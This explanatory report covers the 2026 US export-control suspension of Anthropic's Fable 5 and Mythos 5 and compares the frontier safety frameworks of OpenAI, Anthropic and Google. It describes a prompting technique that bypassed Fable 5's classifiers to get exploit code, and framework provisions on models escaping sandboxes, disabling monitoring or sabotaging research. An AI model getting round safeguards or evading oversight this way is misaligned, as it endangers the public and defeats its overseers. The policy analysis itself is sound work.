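In June 2026 the US government used export law to control access to an AI model for the first time, and the model was already on sale. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Anthropic's main objection was that other public models could do everything the government had seen Fable 5 do.

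### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use its strongest models to defend computer systems. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a blog post by binarybreakaway (2026), traces President Trump's executive order of 2 June (3 June in some news reports) to this restricted release and to Anthropic's warnings about the model.

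The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Under this review, a developer could let the government test such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licences.

Agencies were still designing the review when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for danger. Risky Business' *Anthropic lacks emotional intelligence* reported that the safeguards passed requests about cybersecurity, chemistry, biology or copying the model to an older and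 weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reported that Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, and Opus 4.8 scored 45.7%.

The US and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments, outside testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards.

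### Eighteen days under licence

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took concerns about the model to senior officials.

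What happened next is disputed. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness.

Anthropic received the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required a licence to export either model anywhere or to transfer it to any "foreign person", including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

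| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Any customer | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | Any customer | US organisations approved on 26 June, with talks on adding others |

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, after two weeks of talks. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's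 *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

The second letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense if the danger depends mostly on who is using the model, because the government could review a list of 100 organisations but not the general public.

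On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company described what it had done and promised in the meantime:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
- It will give the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
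- It will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards.
- It will provide staff and computing power for government testing and research.

Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The word "approve" is striking because an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any power to require approval.

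### Treating online access as an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence. The notice takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. BIS had previously used these notices to stop sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

The letter relied on two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown describes. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The military-intelligence rule, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Lutnick wrote that the models could reach such services in China,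 Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The military-intelligence rule suited the order poorly because it concerns particular countries, while the order applied to a Canadian programmer as much as to a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they knew of no precedent for using the rule to require licences worldwide.

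Treating online access as an export was an even bigger departure. When someone uses Fable 5, they send a prompt to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back, while the weights stay where they are. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The AI Diffusion Rule had not restricted this kind of access either. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

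The government's best argument probably starts from the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But it is unclear whether answering a prompt "releases" the model. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that it does, because BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself.

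Officials could reply that access does reveal something, since a rival can copy part of a model's ability by training a new model on the original's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations are more lenient about a similar risk in ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

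Rozenshtein also considers the theory that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might count as "technology", which export law defines to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. This could support a control on dangerous answers, but it is harder to see how it supports a control on the whole model, since most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with weapons.

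The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published software. This defence looks weak because Anthropic had sold access to the public but had never distributed the software, so nobody could pass it on. Customers never receive the model, which makes it hard to call their access an export but equally hard to call the model published.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had been building Fable 5 into its legal software and lost access on 12 June. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June and, according to The Next Web (2026), asked the court to vacate the order. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reported the company's arguments that no export classification covers access to cloud-hosted models and that all frontier models can find software flaws. The government withdrew the licence requirement a week after the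 company sued, which may have left the judge with little to decide. The court seems not to have ruled as of December 2026.

### Could other public models do the same?

Within hours of the order, Anthropic described the flaws shown in the demonstration as minor, relatively simple and already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without anyone having to bypass a safeguard.

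By 30 June, Anthropic had more detailed results showing that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the flaws Fable 5 had found. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit a single flaw. It named eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and cheaper models.

Under export law's formal test for foreign availability, GPT-5.5 would not have counted as a substitute because its maker is American, but Kimi K2.7 might have, at least for the tasks in the demonstration. Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times, so it contained no finding on either model. In a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Department whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same or similar ability, and whether the department had tested all models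 against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Officials described a much more serious danger than Anthropic did. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). CyberScoop reported that Amazon's findings had convinced the administration that people would soon find ways to unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities. On this view, the flaws in the demonstration mattered mainly as a warning about what might follow.

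A group linked to China had also reportedly gained access to Mythos, which raised the fear that it would distil the model. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. If the account was true, a comparison with GPT-5.5 on a few simple flaws was irrelevant, because the government would have been trying to stop someone from copying the whole model.

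Most of the outside security experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter, dated 14 June, asking the government to lift the order and set up a new process for assessing AI risk. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and saw only "questions normal defenders would ask AI". CyberScoop's reporter wrote that one oddity of the government's decision was that the abilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

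These experts were more credible than either party to the dispute, but few of them had seen Amazon's report, and the detailed comparison of models came from Anthropic, which was losing sales every day the order lasted. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reported that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argued for independent testing in place of companies' blog posts. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did examine Fable 5's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic said they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding is evidence of how hard the safeguards are to defeat, but it is little evidence of how the model compares with its rivals once someone has defeated them.

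### One demonstration and the whole model

Even if Anthropic's results are entirely right, they don't show how much danger comes from bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Suppose that Mythos 5 can complete 80 of 100 hacking tasks and an older public model can complete 50 of those 80. Researchers get past Fable 5's safeguards on five tasks, but the older model can complete all five too, so anyone could already do them. The test doesn't show whether the same trick would work on the 30 tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. The bypass adds almost no danger if it works on none of them, but if it works on all 30, anyone who knows the trick effectively has Mythos 5.

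In the post that reported the comparison, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts, so it cannot argue that the underlying models are equal. It claims that Fable 5's safeguards prevent users from accessing this extra ability, so its argument depends on how much of that ability users can access by bypassing them.

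Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It sorts bypasses by how much they unlock. A minor bypass unlocks only an answer that was blocked because of the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic put Amazon's technique in the minor category and said that nobody had found a universal bypass by 30 June.

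That explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that much weaker models could do the same work. Anthropic's post says that Amazon's technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the evidence would be stronger if the post described what happened when staff tried the technique on the hardest tasks. The post also doesn't compare how many attempts or how much expert help each model needed, which matters because two models can produce the same code even if one does it reliably for a beginner and the other only after an expert has shown it where to look.

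The government's reasoning had a similar gap, because a bypass that unlocks routine work doesn't show that another will unlock the dangerous work. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant, so it expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass of some model. If that possibility justified a suspension, the government would have had to suspend every advanced model with safeguards, but it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

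Claims that one model matches another overall would be more relevant, but they need more evidence. In late June one cybersecurity firm claimed that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, had equalled Mythos. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) repeated the claim and then began to qualify it. If GLM-5.2 could match Mythos across many difficult tasks, restricting Fable 5 would have protected very little, because people can download GLM-5.2 and use it without Anthropic's safeguards. If it matched Mythos on only one set of tests, the claim has the same weakness as the comparison with GPT-5.5.

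Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common way to score bypasses. The current proposal has four criteria: how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models; how many different attacks it helps with; how much work it takes to turn it into an attack; and how easily people can find out about it. The baseline for the first criterion moves as existing tools improve, so the same bypass would score lower each time a competitor released a better model. The second criterion addresses the problem in the June dispute, because testers would have to try a bypass on many tasks before scoring it.

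### The costs of acting after release

Anthropic said the order recalled a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders Anthropic had built it for. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, compared the case with encryption, fast computers and communications satellites. In his experience, controls that are too strict push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. He was no more hopeful about loose controls, because a capable rival like China can now make good use of whatever leaks out. He also doubted technical fixes like the new classifier, because no fix is permanent.

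Christopher Padilla, who held a similar post under President George W. Bush, objected mostly to the lack of clear rules. He called the episode "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and pointed out that the same office had a permissive policy on selling advanced AI chips to China.

Whether the control came too late or lasted too long depends on what Amazon's technique could unlock, which remains unresolved. If it could have unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities, the public had access to them for three days before the government acted. If it only unlocked work that cheap models could do, all 18 days of the control were unnecessary. The published evidence fits the second possibility better, although officials may have had intelligence about China that they could not share. Both governments tested the model before release, which would have been a better time to have this argument.

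### The voluntary review that followed

The government began asking for early access before its new review was ready. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned to some users, another AI developer said it had shown its next models to officials and, at their request, would release them first to a small group of partners. The company called this a short-term step.

Officials presented the finished review to AI executives on 4 August. The executive order had laid down the basic process:

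1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model before other customers.

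The threshold follows the most advanced models inside labs in one respect, because officials can assess a model before anyone outside the company has used it. But the 30 days lead up to a planned release to trusted partners. A company that intends to keep a model for its own use has no such release planned, and the order has no provision for it to submit the model.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that a closed model falls under the framework if its scores on hacking benchmarks qualify it as state of the art. People familiar with the framework expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to take part, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to.

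Like the top-ten test in China's draft export controls, this definition compares models with each other. A company a year behind the leaders could release a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 was in June 2026, and the model might escape review because the leaders' models had improved by then. The classified tests may set a fixed level that prevents this, but outsiders cannot check.

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy because they did not know what the threshold was, which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them. It is harder to justify keeping the definition of a covered model secret from the companies that have to apply it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing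 AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September.

Participation is voluntary, but companies have strong reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. They had just seen such concerns raised about an Anthropic model that had been through government testing.

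The reasons for leaving out American open-weight models are less clear, because the White House declined to comment on the framework. Ramkumar presents the exemption as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Lobbying may also have contributed. Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, sent staff to the meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests that Nvidia may have had some influence, but nobody has shown that it changed the text.

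The June suspension would not have worked on an open-weight model. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because it controlled every copy. If it had published the weights on 9 June, anyone who downloaded them before the order came three days later could have kept using the model.

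## What triggers company safety frameworks

The government review that followed the Fable 5 dispute is voluntary and covers only hacking, so what happens to a model before release depends heavily on its developer's own safety policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish one. The policies differ on how early the company has to act but are more alike on what to compare a model with. Their thresholds mostly use a fixed baseline, though all three companies may consider their rivals when deciding how much protection is enough.

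OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it does not seem to have published a new version by early December. Anthropic's latest policy appears to be version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, and Google's appears to be version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from 17 April.

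### When each company has to act

OpenAI promises to test every frontier model it plans to release. It also promises to test some systems it may never release, such as AI agents for internal use that are a substantial advance on earlier ones.

At OpenAI's High level, a model needs security controls first, and protections against misuse can wait until release. A model that is good at hacking also needs protections against its own misbehaviour once OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale, because it could escape its test environment or disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to notice other dangers. For models that speed up AI research, the High level requires only the security controls.

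At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified security and safeguards that meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, it had not written that standard and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Astra reached it before the update, and OpenAI set out stricter requirements for the model in a series of blog posts. Whether this complied with the policy depends on whether blog posts count as specifying a standard.

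OpenAI now applies safeguards earlier than its written policy requires. It monitors all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, such as a web browser, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation, a check for unwanted behaviour, before staff can use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, arranges the safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse added for external release. OpenAI could include these measures in a revised framework, but until then it can change them without changing its policy.

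Anthropic's main duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models, the protections in place and the company's reasons for going ahead. Each report covers every publicly released model. Anthropic has to include an internal model only if it decides that the model could pose risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. If a report covers internal models, it must include those that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

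An unreleased model would not qualify just because it was exceptionally good at designing pathogens. Anthropic gave a reason for this kind of distinction in 2025, when it was deciding which thieves its security had to stop. For biological weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Its fear about automated research was that AI systems would sabotage the company from within, which could happen even if they had no customers.

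The reasoning is sound but incomplete. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, even though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A Risk Report could still cover an internal model that hacks well under the misalignment threshold, if Anthropic relies heavily on the model and gives it access to sensitive systems.

Anthropic also has to report between Risk Reports. When it decides that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision. The policy sets no deadline for making the decision. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the company made the decision on 20 April, the analysis would be due on 20 May, 80 days after first use.

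Google commits to a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, but can skip it for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It runs lighter checks during development, so it might well notice a dangerous ability earlier, but a model it never released might never get the full assessment.

Once Google knows that a model has crossed a threshold, its duties depend on the danger. For misuse, which includes weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, Google needs safeguards only for external deployment. It considers its ordinary background checks and access restrictions sufficient to prevent misuse by its own staff. For research automation and misalignment, it also needs safeguards for high-risk internal deployment. In both cases, it can continue developing the model without those safeguards, but it needs adequate security for the weights.

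The table shows what each policy asks for when a model with a dangerous ability stays inside the company.

| Ability of the internal model | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps novices make known biological weapons | Security controls | Existing security, no published analysis | Security measures |
| Hacks at a dangerous level | Security controls, plus safeguards against misbehaviour for large-scale use | No separate threshold | Security measures |
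| Speeds up AI research dramatically | Security controls, or a halt if it is Critical | Analysis within 30 days of deciding it is significantly riskier | Security measures, plus safeguards for high-risk uses |

All three companies' policies therefore cover some unreleased models, and all three treat research automation as dangerous even before a model is released. OpenAI's policy goes furthest on hacking. It is also the only one that requires the company to stop developing a model because of the model's ability, regardless of what rivals are doing.

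Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an online analysis of Google's policy, welcomed several of the policy's changes but concluded that the policy still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Fixed baselines for the thresholds

OpenAI first uses a baseline to decide which kinds of danger to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The fifth criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it on the same scale, at the same cost or with the same skills using existing tools, such as those of 2021, and no frontier AI.

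OpenAI counts a danger as net new only if people could not have caused it without frontier AI, so a competitor's release can't remove a danger from OpenAI's list. For example, if a rival releases a model that lets novices make biological weapons, the danger is still net new because it still depends on frontier AI.

OpenAI's thresholds use different baselines. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the High threshold for AI research if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The High threshold for hacking has no date. A model reaches it by removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale cyberattacks, and a company that wanted a moving baseline could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once somebody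 else's model has removed it.

Anthropic gives a dated baseline for only one of its thresholds, the one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team that would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only a few hundred, could instead use the model to design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that "otherwise" could mean, for example, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

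Google sets its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. This is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline, since few people used such systems before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic's baseline is slightly more lenient, because any help GPT-4 could already give in 2023 does not count against a new model.

| Threshold | What the company compares the model with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological and chemical weapons | Tools of 2021 |
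| OpenAI, AI research | Its own researchers or rate of progress in 2024 |
| OpenAI, hacking | No date |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, AI research | Its fastest sustained progress without much help from AI |
| Google, misuse | A world without generative AI |
| Google, AI research | Historical rates of progress, or the work of its own research teams |

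Whether a baseline dates from 2021 or 2023 matters much less than that none of them changes when a rival releases a model. Fixed baselines become outdated, though, and the companies have set no date for renewing them. The companies take the market into account in another way.

### How rivals affect the safeguards

OpenAI allows for a rival that develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. This could raise the world's risk so much that OpenAI's own safeguards achieve little. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that it has happened, it may lower its requirements for that kind of danger, on three conditions:

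- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom. It works well when a rival has moderately good safeguards, because OpenAI's would have to be more protective. But it does little if the rival publishes a dangerous model's weights, since users can remove the safeguards and almost any safeguard is more protective than none. OpenAI would then be constrained only by its own judgement of what "meaningfully" means.

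OpenAI can also take rivals' models into account under fewer conditions. Whenever its safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI does not have to announce how much this affected the decision. A rival with weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI using the formal clause.

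Google applies the same idea in its ordinary process for misuse. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to materially increase the risk. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Google doesn't require a public announcement or special approval for either decision.

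But Google leaves rivals' models out of the factors it lists for judging safeguards against misalignment and automated research. The distinction is sensible, because if Google's own model sabotages its research, the harm to Google is the same whether or not a competitor's model might do the same to the competitor. Google can still use other companies' practice as its security standard for both kinds of danger.

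Anthropic has the most elaborate procedure. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and defends its decision partly by arguing that its models add little risk, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and what benefits justify continuing. In that case, it must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

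Usually the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report and tell the board afterwards. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, must both explicitly approve the report. These extra approvals make the marginal-risk argument harder to use casually, but they don't set a level of risk that the board and the trust must refuse.

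In its older, stricter policy, Anthropic promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in February 2026. It now separates what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot promise to do alone.

### Anthropic's research threshold

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The company can also reach the threshold without such a model if AI progress becomes twice as fast, automation is plausibly a major cause, and a continuation of the trend seems likely to speed progress up further.

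Progress compounds, so doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power triples in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Two years of such progress in one year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase.

Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. In April it clarified that crossing the threshold required the speed of AI progress to double, not just researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases in which AI tools greatly sped up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons.

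There is a good argument for the July change. The threshold is meant to identify the point at which AI improves itself faster and faster, and if progress is steady because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may simply continue. But the change also made the threshold harder to meet, only months before Anthropic met it. When a company can redefine a threshold while approaching it, someone outside the company needs to check the result.

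Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR wrote that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

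On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with regulators before selling shares to the public. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The two findings are compatible because METR measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. Models could be improving twice as fast at well-specified tasks but more slowly at open-ended research. Still, METR's estimate makes it harder to treat the acceleration as only a forecast. If METR was also right about the August report, the report's readers had less warning than Anthropic could have given them from its own data.

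Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers speed up their own research, which is a reasonable worry if the evidence describes how the acceleration works. Everyone else has to rely on METR's summary.

Anthropic's threshold has the earliest trigger in any of the three policies, because the word "expect" lets it take effect before the model that justifies it exists. A model reaches Google's lower threshold for AI research only after it "has been used" to accelerate AI development and progress has substantially accelerated as a result. OpenAI's Critical level has both an early and a late test. The early test is an AI agent better than human research scientists, and the late test is a jump between model generations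 in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's late test.

The consequences of meeting the threshold also differ. OpenAI would have to halt development until it had a Critical standard. Anthropic can continue development, but it has to take measures that include doing ambitious security research, logging all its critical development work and using AI to check the logs for threats, and systematically testing its models' behaviour.

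Anthropic's policy also calls a model "highly capable" if the company concludes that the model crosses the threshold. If a Risk Report covers such a model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish an opinion. It is unclear how this requirement applies when Anthropic meets the threshold through a forecast, because a forecast about future models doesn't identify any current model that has crossed it.

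### Ten releases with a small increase each

Companies that use marginal risk judge one decision at a time, but the increases in risk can add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 out of 1,000 untrained people would succeed if they tried to make a dangerous pathogen with the tools of 2021. A rule lets a company release a model if it raises the number of successes by no more than 25% over whatever is already on sale. If several companies take turns releasing ten models in total, and each model uses the full allowance, about 93 of the 1,000 would succeed after the tenth release.

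| Release | Successes per 1,000 | Increase over the models on sale | Increase over 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.5 | 25% | 25% |
| Third | 19.5 | 25% | 95% |
| Fourth | 24.4 | 25% | 144% |
| Seventh | 47.7 | 25% | 377% |
| Tenth | 93.1 | 25% | 831% |

Every company has followed the rule, and the number of successes is more than nine times what it was. No single release is responsible for much of the increase. If the rule had used a fixed baseline and allowed at most a doubling since 2021, it would have permitted the first three models and stopped the fourth.

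Small steps are also much harder to measure. Suppose evaluators compare a group using the new model with a group using older tools, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 28,000 people per group to detect the first step, from 10 successes per 1,000 to 12.5, but only a little over 100 per group to detect the whole increase, from 10 to 93. No company is going to recruit 56,000 people to make even harmless pathogens in a laboratory, so a company testing each release against the one before it would probably find no difference in any of the ten comparisons.

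None of the three companies has adopted the rule in the example. OpenAI and Google use fixed baselines, so increases would add up and their models would eventually cross the threshold, whatever was already on the market. The problem returns after a model crosses the threshold, when the company decides how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI may lower its requirements if this doesn't "meaningfully" increase overall risk, and Google may count a rival's weak safeguards in favour of a release. Neither has to track how much risk such decisions have added in total since the baseline year.

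Anthropic comes closer to doing so. Its Risk Reports must assess the absolute risk that each danger still poses after the company's protections, so a reader could compare successive reports and see whether the total has grown. But the reports may be hard to compare if they describe the risk in words rather than numbers, and a large total would not by itself prevent the next release.

### When a rival offers the same model

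The best reply to the example is that a company that refuses to make the fourth release may not make the public any safer. If a rival releases an equally capable model the same week, 24.4 of every 1,000 attempts still succeed, and the company that held back loses its customers.

Anthropic argues that one developer pausing could make things worse if others continue with weak protections. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. When Anthropic wrote this into its policy, it said the situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

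This argument is strong when the rival's model is already available to the same people and does the dangerous task equally well. If an open-weight model met those conditions, a closed developer's safeguards would prevent little additional harm. The argument is weaker when the rival's model has yet to be released. If it arrives two months later and 1,000 people try to make the pathogen in the meantime, the delay prevents about five successes (24.4 minus 19.5), which is a lot for a danger this serious. Two months would also give defenders time to prepare, such as by fixing software flaws that both models could find.

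This argument is weaker still when the rival reasons the same way. Suppose two companies each have the fourth model ready, and each would hold it back if the other did. If both assume the other will release, both release, and each can then point to the other as proof that restraint would have been useless. Both predictions were correct, but the companies could have avoided the result by agreeing to hold back. The US government's case for raising its computer limits was similarly circular, since American sales helped create the availability that justified more American sales.

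Anthropic tries to deal with the problem through commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply once it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
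| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show it is safe | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor close behind with weak protections | No commitment to delay |

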